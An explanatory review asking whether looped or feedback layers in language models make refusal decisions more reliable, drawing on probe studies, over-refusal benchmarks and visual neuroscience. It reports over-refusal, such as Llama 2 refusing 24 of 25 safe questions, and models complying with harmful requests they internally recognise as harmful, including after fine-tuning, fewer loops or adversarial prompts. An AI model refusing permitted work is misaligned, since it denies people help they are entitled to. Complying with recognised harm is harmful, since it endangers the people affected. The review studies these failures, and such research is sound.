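# Recurrence and top-down feedback in language models: do they make safety judgments more reliable?

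## Safety judgments, ambiguous requests and repeated layers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will attempt almost any request, but their developers train them to refuse the small share where a good answer would help somebody do harm. Deciding which requests to refuse is a safety judgment. Models sometimes help with requests they should refuse, or refuse harmless questions that contain an alarming word.

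Nearly all language models are transformers, a 2017 design in which text goes once through a fixed stack of layers. Some researchers have built variants without this restriction. A looped model applies the same block of layers several times before producing a word, and a feedback connection carries a later layer's output back to an earlier layer. The brain has many feedback connections, which seem to matter most when an image is hard to make out. By analogy, a model that can process a request more than once might judge unclear requests better. Direct tests of this idea date mostly from October 2025 onwards and use small open models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

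### The single upward pass

A transformer turns each token of the prompt, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Each layer in turn updates these hidden states. Within a layer, attention first brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and a feedforward step then transforms each token's state separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer.

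*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes how information can move through a transformer's layers. If h(i, ℓ) is the hidden state of token i after layer ℓ, attention carries information from h(i, ℓ) to h(j, ℓ+1), where j is the same token or a later one, so attention only moves information up. Information returns to the bottom only through the token that the model writes, which becomes new input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the choice of one token carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, and the bottom layers can't access anything else the top layers computed.

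Layer 5 cannot use layer 20's conclusion about a token, because layer 5 has finished with that token before layer 20 starts. When the model processes the next token, layer 5 still has access only to layer 4's output for the earlier tokens. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) described this limit early on in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, and added that the number of layers caps how many times a model can revise its state. As a result, unless the model writes out some reasoning first, it chooses the first word of its reply, which often commits it to refusing or helping, after a single pass of the prompt through its layers.

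An example unrelated to safety shows how a single pass through the layers can keep a model from using knowledge it has. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, had six open models complete phrases such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which requires getting from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. The researchers could read Lennon out of the hidden state in the early layers, but Ono only in later ones. They then collected cases where a model knew both facts separately but failed to combine them. They attributed these failures to the first step sometimes finishing too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the knowledge needed for the second. To test this, they copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and let the computation continue from there. In up to 66% of the failures, at least one such copy produced the right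 answer. That figure is an upper limit because it assumes the best pair of layers for each phrase, whereas a connection built into a model would have to work without that pair being known in advance.

### Recognising harm, acting on it, and doing so consistently

A good safety judgment has three parts. The model's hidden state must hold information that separates a harmful request from harmless ones. The model must act on that information by refusing or by limiting what it gives. Both must happen consistently, regardless of the user's wording or the operator's settings.

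A model can help with a request even when its hidden state indicates that the request is harmful. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) ran Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a small looped model, with two loops instead of its usual four. Harmfulness was as easy to read from the hidden state as with four loops, but the share of harmful requests that received real help rose from 3.8% to 20.5%.

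Something similar happens with harmless questions. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested Llama 2, Meta's chat model of that year, with its original system prompt on 25 questions about violence or theft in sports, video games and other safe settings. The model fully refused 24. Most of its replies acknowledged the safe setting and refused anyway, so a better reading of the question probably wouldn't have changed much.

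Consistency has to be measured separately because average refusal rates don't show it. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) wrote five paraphrases for each of 2,000 harmless prompts and tested several models on the full set. Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500. For each refusal, they found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted and scored how sharply the model's processing differed between the refused prompt and the accepted ones. About 41% of Mistral's refusals passed the threshold for serious inconsistency, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The similarity check on the paraphrases was rather loose, so some of these pairs may differ in meaning as well as wording.

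A model's safety judgments can also change with the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models, 20 times each, varying only these two settings. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew a mixture of refusals, partial help and full help. Some of this variation is noise from the model that graded the replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, responses varied by far the most on requests for copyrighted text, where it is less obvious what counts as harm.

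"More reliable" could mean an improvement in any of these three parts, and a change that improves one may leave another unchanged or make it worse.

### Two kinds of ambiguity

Someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a computer program. This is resolvable ambiguity, in which the wording (here, "kill") is misleading but the text, fully processed, shows whether the request is harmful. Röttger and colleagues contrast this question with "kill a person", a change of two words that reverses the right answer. They attribute false refusals of such questions to oversensitivity to particular words.

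Whether a request is harmful can depend on a fact about the user that the text does not contain. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, gives the example of two people who might ask which documents are needed to verify someone's identity. One is a notary preparing for a signing, and the other is collecting material for identity theft. Many such requests come up in professional fields. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts agreed that 50 requests were ambiguous, either because the same skill serves attackers and defenders or because the request left out the authorisation, the target or the circumstances.

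Further processing cannot settle a request like that. Suppose 100 people send the identity question in exactly the same words and with no other context, 97 of them for ordinary reasons and 3 for fraud. All 100 prompts produce the same hidden state, after one loop or after fifty, and no reading of that state will pick out the three. Information theory has a general form of the point, the data-processing inequality. If the hidden state Z depends on the user's purpose Y only through the prompt X, then

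I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Loops and feedback can bring Z closer to the limit that X sets. Raising the limit takes more text, which the model can get by asking a question back, or which the user or operator can supply as context.

Some answers are still better than others when the model doesn't know who is asking. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from training models to infer the user's intent and then either comply or refuse. An earlier model, o3, had fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics but refused a blunter request for the same facts. The newer training scores each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiplies the two scores. An unsafe reply therefore scores zero, while a partial answer that would be acceptable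 whoever asked can still score well.

Feedback might also make models more consistent in how they treat ambiguous requests, though it could not supply information the requests leave out. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 115 tasks. Each task had a benign, a malicious and a dual-use version (one that could serve either purpose), with four paraphrases of each dual-use prompt. Small changes of wording could change whether the reply to a dual-use prompt was safe. Since the paraphrases keep the same meaning and the same ambiguity, better processing could in principle remove this error.

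### Measures

The refusal gap is a model's refusal rate on harmful requests minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that receive real help, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The table compares five invented models, each given 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. It assumes that every reply is either a refusal or real help.

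| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Refuses nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Strict | 95 | 45 | 0.50 | 5% |
| Lenient | 55 | 5 | 0.50 | 45% |
| Discerning | 90 | 10 | 0.80 | 10% |

The model that refuses everything never helps with harm, but its refusal gap is 1.00 − 1.00 = 0, the same as for the model that refuses nothing, because neither distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The strict and lenient models have equal gaps but would behave very differently in use, so the gap should be reported with one of the other numbers. In practice, replies can also be garbled or off topic, which makes harmful compliance lower than the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse.

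Refusal rates on harmful requests alone can make a model look much better than it is. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models in *OR-Bench* and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones. Much of the apparent safety in that comparison accompanied a general reluctance to answer.

To measure recognition, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's hidden states to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They usually score it by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. With 100 of each there are 10,000 pairs, and an AUC of 0.97 means the probe orders 9,700 of them correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. A high AUC shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the rest of the model uses it. If a probe already scores 0.97 on blunt requests, extra loops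 can improve the score very little, so the choice of test requests matters a lot.

### Test sets

Three of the common test sets contain ambiguous requests. XSTest has 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, plus 200 unsafe contrasts, and almost all of its ambiguity can be resolved. It has also become easy. Cui and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all the safe questions properly. Their own OR-Bench is borderline by design, with 80,000 safe prompts that models tend to refuse, including about 1,000 hard ones, and 600 toxic prompts. For example, they say that a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for deserves an answer, although nobody can check the stated purpose. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, and describes some of the harmless ones as borderline.

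The other two, HEx-PHI and HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so neither can be used by itself to measure a refusal gap. HEx-PHI, from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), has 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 prohibited uses. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, and Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) removed or altered those that many people might want for good reasons. Unlike OpenSafeIntent, none of the five varies the user's purpose while keeping the task the same, so they are of little use for studying underdetermined requests.

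### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis being tested is that loops and feedback help because they let early layers reprocess a word using the output of later layers. In the Python question, the first pass might interpret "kill" as violent, and a second pass could correct that reading and everything computed from it. If the hypothesis is right, loops and feedback should help most with requests whose ambiguity can be resolved.

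A rival explanation is that extra loops only add depth. A block of 24 layers applied four times performs 96 layer updates, and an ordinary model with 96 separate layers might do as well or better without looping. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Ouro models, describes looping both as a deep transformer whose layers share their weights and as step-by-step refinement of the hidden state. It reports that harmful output on HEx-PHI falls as the loop count rises, even beyond the count used in training. Both accounts predict this result, but so does a third, in which the model refuses more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

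A comparison by Azizi and colleagues is some evidence against treating loops and layers as interchangeable. When they removed 2 of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model, it kept 63% of its accuracy on maths problems and 89% of its refusal gap. When they cut Ouro-1.4B-Thinking from four loops to one, it kept 40% of its accuracy and 16% of its refusal gap. But Ouro was trained to make a prediction at every loop, whereas Qwen3 was not trained to run with layers missing. A fairer test would train a looped model and a deeper ordinary one on the same data, give them equal computation, and compare their refusal gaps on misleadingly worded requests and plain ones.

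## How an ordinary model recognises a harmful request

Loops and feedback can improve harm recognition only where it is lacking. If an ordinary transformer's hidden states already separate a harmful request from harmless ones well before the last layer, a wrong reply has some other cause, and better recognition won't fix it. To check for this separation, researchers train a probe on each layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then compare the probes' results with the model's replies.

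### Where harm becomes readable

When a harmful request is blunt, a model's hidden states distinguish it from harmless ones almost from the first layer. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained small probes on the last token's hidden state at every layer of seven open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, a probe could barely separate harmful from harmless prompts before the first layer but separated them well after it, and AUC came close to 1 in deeper layers. Probes reached up to 99% accuracy before the model had produced a word, and they often detected harmful requests even when the model then complied.

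A jump at the first layer is somewhat suspect because one layer has combined information across tokens only once. That may be enough to register vocabulary, but it is hardly enough to work out what somebody wants. The training data adds to the doubt. The harmful prompts were captions for explicit images, and the harmless ones were descriptions of home scenes generated by another model, so sexual vocabulary alone would separate most of them. When the researchers tested a detector combining several layers on a mixed set of tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, its AUC was between 0.60 and 0.78, depending on the model.

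With harder prompts, probe accuracy rises more gradually across the layers. *NeuroBreak* (2025) used a safety test set that included adversarial prompts, and its probes' accuracy rose from 76% in the shallow layers to 93% in later ones.

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *HERALD*, followed the signal from layer to layer instead of scoring each layer separately. At each layer ℓ they used labelled prompts to find a harm direction v(ℓ), along which harmful and harmless prompts differ most relative to the variation within each group. They then measured how closely the last token's hidden state h(ℓ) points that way:

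p(ℓ) = h(ℓ) · v(ℓ) / (‖h(ℓ)‖ ‖v(ℓ)‖).

A p of 0 means the hidden state has no component in the harm direction, and 1 means it points exactly along it. For harmful prompts, p stayed near zero until about layer 8, then rose steadily through the middle layers and finished at roughly 0.4 or more, while for harmless prompts it hovered around zero. HERALD summarises how p changes across the layers in seven numbers, including the final value, the total rise and the layer where the signal first stands out. A classifier with 288 parameters then labels the prompt using these numbers.

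These curves are compatible with the early jump that Liu and colleagues found. A probe can separate the two groups using even a small, consistent difference, whereas p measures how much of the hidden state lies in the harm direction.

On WildJailbreak, a set that includes adversarial prompts, HERALD achieved an F1 score of 98.4 with OLMo2-7B. The best of four guard models, which are separate models that screen prompts, scored 96.9. F1 has a maximum of 100 and falls with both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. With the other three models, HERALD scored 92.1 to 95.8, below the best guard. Using the whole path across layers instead of the final layer's value alone raised F1 only from 84.7 to 86.3, averaged over eight test sets with Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing the learned directions with random ones still gave 77.2.

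The layer at which the signal first stood out varied with the kind of harm. It was about layer 7 for adversarial prompts and about layer 19 for social stereotypes, which may contain no alarming words. Adversarial wording apparently did not delay the signal. HERALD also did worst relative to the best guard on two test sets where Mohammad and Bayazıt suspect the harm is implicit or depends on context. If ordinary models do run short of processing, they are more likely to do so on requests of that kind.

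### What the probes may have learned instead

All of this depends on the probes detecting harm, and *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons to doubt that they do. Its probes scored above 98% on new prompts from their training datasets but failed badly on other datasets. One probe, trained on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B, labelled only 13% of HarmBench's requests as harmful. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases also usually scored above 95% on the familiar datasets.

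To test what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes labelled most of these harmless versions as harmful, getting only 8% to 37% right. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%, which shows that much of what the probes had learned was how test sets phrase harmful requests. Single words also misled the probes, which wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe questions. Using deeper layers did not solve the problem, since probes on the first, middle and last layers all lost most of their accuracy on unfamiliar harmful prompts.

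The 13% figure probably overstates how much information was missing. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a probe's accuracy on it depends on its threshold as well as on how it ranks prompts. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained probes on eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on requests from unfamiliar sources. With the original threshold, the probes caught only 27% to 51% of the harmful requests, but their AUC against ordinary requests was still 0.83 to 0.96, compared with almost 1 on familiar sources. The AUC of 0.83 to 0.96 is the better estimate of how well these hidden states separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and it leaves some room for improvement.

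Wang and colleagues do not conclude that the models themselves cannot tell the difference. When they asked three models directly whether prompts were safe, each model classified at least 96% correctly on four standard datasets. But the paper reports no such test on the altered requests, which would have been a better check of whether the models also relied on phrasing.

Asking a model to classify a request also seems to make harm easier to read from its hidden states. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's request and trained a probe on the instruction's last token, each time testing it on a dataset left out of training. With Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction to label the input malicious or benign raised the average AUC by 3.8 points (on a scale of 100) and the HarmBench AUC from 81 to 91. Meaningless labels, A and B, worked nearly as well.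 An unrelated fact about the ocean barely changed the AUC, though it also gave the model extra tokens to process. At least for Llama, more computation helped only when it was directed at sorting the request, but Gemma 4 12B gained a little from the irrelevant text.

### How a refusal forms

Refusal has its own signal in a model's hidden states. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, calculated a "refusal direction" as the difference between a model's average hidden states on harmful and on harmless requests. Adding this direction to the hidden states made models refuse harmless instructions. But Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later identified several directions that drive refusal independently.

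Researchers have also tried to find which layers produce refusals. Earlier studies, cited by Liu and colleagues, linked safety behaviour to a continuous band of middle layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) started with a base model, which has had no safety training, and copied in feedforward blocks from its safety-trained counterpart, choosing at each step the block that added the most refusals. The results suggest that refusal depends on feedforward blocks and on the middle of the network.

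Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, separated the contributions of attention and feedforward steps ("MLP" is another name for the latter) in 18 pairs of base and chat models. For each step they measured how well a probe could separate harmful from harmless prompts using only what that step added to the hidden state. They also measured how far the step moved the model towards refusing. To do this they converted the hidden state into word probabilities before and after the step, as though the model were about to answer from that layer, and computed

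R = log(total probability of refusal words ÷ total probability of compliance words).

If a step changes this ratio from 1:1 to 4:1, R rises by log 4, or about 1.4. The researchers averaged the rise over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones, so a step that encourages refusal equally for all prompts scores zero.

In all 36 models, the attention steps added more readable information about harm than the feedforward steps did, especially in early layers. In all 18 chat models, the feedforward steps contributed more to refusal than the attention steps did. A median of 64% of the feedforward steps' positive contribution came from the final quarter of the layers, compared with 23% in the base models. Overall, though, the probes' AUC was no higher in chat models than in base models. Training on ordinary text seems to produce most of the ability to recognise harm, and later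 training seems mainly to teach the model to refuse when it recognises harm.

An intervention supports a causal link between attention in earlier layers and the feedforward blocks in later ones. Altering the earlier attention outputs shifted the final refusal score, and restoring the original feedforward outputs in later layers undid much more of this shift than restoring the attention outputs there. The exact depth at which refusal arises is less certain. Reading word probabilities from a middle layer is a crude measure, because only the last layer's output normally becomes words. When Weng and colleagues gave both members of a pair the same input and measured at the same position, the depth profile varied between models. This may be why the transplants point to the middle layers while the word probabilities point to the last ones. A middle block could be necessary for a refusal many layers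 before refusal words become likely.

### When a model recognises harm and complies

Chat models receive each request inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark the start of the model's turn. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states at the last token of the request and the last token of the template. At the end of the request, the states for harmful requests that the model accepted tended to be close to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they were closer to those for accepted harmless requests. The states for refused harmless requests were close to those for other harmless requests at the end of the request, but close to those for other refused requests at the end of the template. In a LessWrong post of the same title, the researchers add that removing the template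 tokens after the request greatly reduced refusals of harmful instructions.

They then tested whether harmfulness and refusal have separate effects. They appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness result is fairly convincing, but the refusal result is harder to interpret, because "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request and a push towards refusal would also favour a word like that. When a reader questioned what "refusal" meant in this test, the researchers replied that the direction may simply elicit refusal words, which is shallower than a decision to decline.

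Cao and colleagues found the same split on a larger scale by studying models whose refusals had weakened. Fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless data can make it comply with more harmful requests. They trained probes on the original models, froze them and applied them to 138 fine-tuned versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points. Because AUC was already near its maximum, they also measured separation, the gap between the average probe scores of harmful and harmless requests divided by the spread within each group. The table gives the median share of the original separation that remained in models whose refusals had weakened.

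| Test requests | Last token of the request | Last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the probe's training data | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Unfamiliar sources | 0.84 | 0.46 |

On requests from familiar sources, fine-tuning left recognition at the end of the request intact, even in a model that now complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and those that a model went on to answer had moved furthest. The AUC there was still at least 0.98, so harmful and harmless requests could still be told apart, but the frozen probe's original threshold now missed a median of 39% of harmful requests.

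The drift may accompany the compliance without causing it. The model computes the first word of its reply at the last token of the template, so any change in how the reply begins will alter the hidden state there. Cao and colleagues checked this with a probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm. That probe also lost separation at that token, but its losses followed the change in refusals much less closely.

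Models without this fine-tuning can also comply after recognising a request as harmful. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts scored as harmful at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer. In individual cases, skipping or restoring a single later layer reversed the outcome. Liu and colleagues report that one class of adversarial prompts reduced refusals by 41% but middle-layer probe performance by only 6%.

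Too little processing therefore probably doesn't explain most failures on plainly harmful requests. The information is usually present by the middle layers, so the model has many more layers in which to use it. Additional loops might still help the model act on what it has recognised, but the feedback hypothesis predicts a different benefit.

These probe results don't show which information a refusal depends on. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, using 42 pairs of matched requests. The experiment copied part of the hidden state from one request in a pair to the other and measured how far the model's behaviour shifted towards its response to the first. The copied part began as a single harm direction and was widened to include more of the information that distinguishes moral from neutral text.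 As it widened, the effect on the model's moral judgments kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what the single harm direction had produced. OLMo-3's refusals therefore barely used some of the moral information that a probe could detect. Refusals in Llama 3.1 8B did draw on broader moral content, while the result for Qwen2.5 7B was unclear.

### Requests that only look harmful

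There is much less evidence on the requests that matter most to the feedback hypothesis. None of these studies reports how a probe's AUC changes from layer to layer on XSTest or OR-Bench alone, or on dual-use requests. The available evidence consists of single measurements and some plots of hidden states at different depths, so we do not know whether models generally recognise harm in later layers when the wording is misleading.

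The signal appears to be weaker when harmless requests are hard to tell from harmful ones. When Cao and colleagues tested their probes at the end of the request, the AUC for separating OR-Bench's hard safe prompts from harmful requests was 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the model. For ordinary harmless requests, it was 0.83 to 0.96.

The results also differed sharply between the two token positions. Probes at the end of the template flagged 47% to 83% of the hard OR-Bench prompts as harmful, while probes at the end of the request flagged only 1% to 6%. The model seems to recognise these prompts as harmless but is still inclined to refuse them, which would agree with Zhao and colleagues. But the probes at the end of the request also missed about half or more of the harmful requests from unfamiliar sources, so their low false-alarm rate is partly due to a threshold that flags very little.

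Weng and colleagues found signs that models partly mistake some safe questions for harmful ones. Among XSTest's safe questions, those a model refused scored higher than those it answered on both harm recognition and the push towards refusal, although their recognition scores stayed below those of typical harmful prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that hard OR-Bench prompts lie nearer to harmful requests in the hidden states of two 7-billion-parameter models, while easier ones lie nearer to harmless requests. If some false refusals begin with a misreading, further processing could correct them.

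*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) examined the layers where harmful and normal prompts diverge. In those layers, a weak classifier had trouble telling normal prompts from harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The paper treats this as a failure to distinguish them, but both groups are harmless, so a model that understood them correctly might well represent them alike.

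Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) give the closest thing to a layer-by-layer account in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They plotted hidden states from Llama 2 7B Chat in two dimensions for harmful requests and for harmless ones that the model tends to refuse. The two groups were visibly distinct at layer 13, in the middle of the model, but overlapped more and more in deeper layers. Such plots show the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and harm may not be among them, so a probe might still separate groups that look mixed. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for the feedback hypothesis, which needs later layers to represent the request better than earlier ones.

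## What feedback does when the brain sees a degraded image

People can usually recognise a car even when a hedge hides much of it. The analogy behind the feedback hypothesis comes from research on how the brain does this. That research shows fairly clearly that hard images take more processing than easy ones. It is harder to tell whether the extra processing depends on signals returning from higher areas to lower ones, because most experiments cannot separate such signals from processing within a single area.

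### The first upward sweep

Signals from the eye enter the cortex at an area called V1, where each neuron responds to simple features, such as edges, in a small part of the view. The signals then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. The combined activity of IT neurons indicates which object is present, largely regardless of its position, size or background.

This first upward sweep is fast. In their review *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly (2014) put IT's first responses at about 80 to 100 milliseconds after an image appears. Categorisation is complete by about 150 milliseconds. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* reports that humans and macaques can recognise objects accurately after seeing them for less than 100 milliseconds, and that in natural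 viewing the eyes move every 200 to 250 milliseconds.

These speeds are the main argument for a feedforward account, in which the brain recognises an ordinary object almost entirely in a single upward pass. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* describes this account as a simple but powerful first approximation, and feedforward models were the best available predictors of IT activity when the paper appeared. But the paper also notes that IT responses keep changing while the image stays the same, which suggests that the account is incomplete.

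### Lateral and top-down recurrence

In lateral recurrence, neurons within one area keep influencing each other after the first signals arrive. Top-down recurrence runs from a higher area to a lower one, for example from IT to V4, or from the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain to IT. According to Wyatte and colleagues, top-down connections in the visual system are nearly as dense as upward ones.

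In a language model, the nearest equivalent of lateral recurrence is a single layer applied repeatedly to its own output. Top-down recurrence is closer to a feedback connection, or to a loop over several layers that returns the last layer's output to the first. Evidence for lateral recurrence therefore gives little support to the idea that early layers need the results of later ones.

This difference can be hard to see because researchers use the same terms differently. Wyatte and colleagues call feedback between neighbouring areas "local" recurrence, although it is top-down. Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, use "local" for recurrence within the visual areas, as opposed to long-range feedback from the prefrontal cortex. Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*,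 define recurrence to include lateral connections and feedback of any range.

Timing can help separate short-range feedback from the signals that direct attention. Wyatte and colleagues report that feedback can reach a neighbouring lower area within 10 milliseconds of the higher area's first response, early enough to affect categorisation. The signals that direct attention come from frontal and parietal areas and reach early visual areas after 150 to 170 milliseconds at the soonest, and more often after 200 to 300. In one experiment they describe, V1's activity changed 100 to 120 milliseconds after the image appeared, about 11 milliseconds after nearby higher areas had responded. The change occurred regardless of where the viewer was attending, so attention is an unlikely cause. But lateral signals can also be fast, so timing alone cannot distinguish them from short-range feedback.

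### Hard images take longer

Rajaei and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 15 people using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic activity from outside the head with millisecond precision. Each image appeared for 34 milliseconds and showed an object that was fully visible, 60% covered or 80% covered. For every millisecond of the recording, they trained a classifier to work out from the MEG signal which of two images had been shown. For fully visible objects, its accuracy first rose above chance 79 milliseconds after the image appeared and peaked at 139 milliseconds. For objects that were 60% covered, it rose above chance at 123 milliseconds and peaked at 199. It was never reliably above chance for objects that were 80% covered, although people could still categorise some of them.

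A weak signal might also take longer to detect, even if the brain processed it at the normal speed. To check this, the researchers trained classifiers on visible objects and tested them on covered ones, then did the reverse. If covering an object only weakened the signal, training on the visible objects should have worked better than training on the covered ones, but they found no such difference. The matching activity tended to occur later for the covered objects, as it would if the brain took longer to reach the same state.

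Other studies have found similar delays. Wyatte and colleagues give an average delay of about 50 milliseconds for object-selective responses in IT. Rajaei and colleagues compare their result with that of Tang and colleagues, who recorded from electrodes inside the brains of people with epilepsy and found a delay of about 100 milliseconds when part of an object was missing. Those images showed nothing covering the missing part, which may have made the task harder.

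Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) ran a larger experiment without assuming in advance which images would be hard. They tested 88 people, two monkeys and AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier without recurrence, on 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, some covered, cluttered or deformed. They picked 266 "challenge" images that the monkeys identified much better than AlexNet did, and 149 control images on which the monkeys and AlexNet did about equally well.

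The researchers recorded activity at 424 sites in the monkeys' IT and trained classifiers to identify the object from each 10-millisecond window. For each image, they noted when the classifier became as accurate as the monkeys. This took a median of 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images. IT neurons started responding to both sets at almost the same time, so the delay was not caused by the signal arriving late. About 24 milliseconds of the delay remained even after the researchers equalised contrast and similar properties across the two sets. The delay also appeared when the monkeys looked at the images without doing a task, and in recordings from untrained monkeys.

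Properties such as occlusion, object size and position only weakly predicted how late an image would be solved. The gap between AlexNet's performance and the monkeys' was a better predictor. The researchers also looked through the two sets of images and saw no single property that distinguished them. "Degraded" is therefore only a rough name for the images that need extra time.

Kar and colleagues could not tell where the extra processing happened. They list feedback from IT to lower areas, feedback to IT from the prefrontal cortex, lateral recurrence within IT and loops through deeper brain structures, and say several of these could operate together. Rajaei and colleagues favour recurrence within the visual areas, partly because object information stayed strongest around the same sensors from 110 to 200 milliseconds, and partly because earlier studies found that most prefrontal feedback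 arrives after 200 milliseconds. They do not rule out long-range feedback for more complicated scenes.

Some timing results suggest a top-down path. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*, a review of how the brain completes partly hidden shapes, describes a study in which V2 neurons responded to occluded objects 30 milliseconds before V1 neurons did. This reverses the usual order, which would make sense if V2 were sending information down to V1. In *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, people saw images in very quick succession. When each image was shown more briefly, the first feedforward sweep peaked earlier, presumably because the next image cut it off, but category information emerged later in higher areas. The researchers traced the recurrent activity to early visual cortex at about the time category information was emerging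 in the higher areas, which fits feedback from those areas but does not prove it.

### Interrupting the process

A delay shows that the brain is doing something for longer, but recognition may not depend on it. Researchers often test whether it does with backward masking, in which they show a target image briefly and then replace it with a patterned image, the mask. The usual explanation is that the first sweep of activity from the target has already moved on to higher areas by the time the mask appears. When feedback about the target returns to lower areas, they are processing the mask, and the mismatch disrupts recognition.

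Rajaei and colleagues added a mask to half of their trials. Masks reduced both the MEG signal and how well people categorised occluded objects, but had no significant effect on either when the objects were fully visible. At 60% occlusion with a mask, the classifier's accuracy was never above chance. The drop was clearest between 185 and 237 milliseconds, around when accuracy would normally have peaked.

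Kar and colleagues varied how long monkeys saw an image before the mask appeared. They measured performance as d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises with better discrimination. When the monkeys saw images for 67 milliseconds, they scored 0.81 lower on challenge images than on control images. At 267 milliseconds the difference had disappeared, as expected if hard images need more time but not more information.

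These results support the view that easy images need no recurrence, but a study by Xie and colleagues complicates it. They showed people 24 everyday objects in plain view against natural backgrounds. They recorded 31 people with EEG, which measures electrical activity at the scalp, and 27 with brain scans. A mask followed each object after either 17 or 600 milliseconds. The early mask changed the brain's response from about 100 milliseconds on, and a classifier trained on trials with one delay did much worse on trials with the other. In a higher visual area, activity after an early mask mostly matched features of medium complexity, whereas activity before a late mask matched more complex ones.

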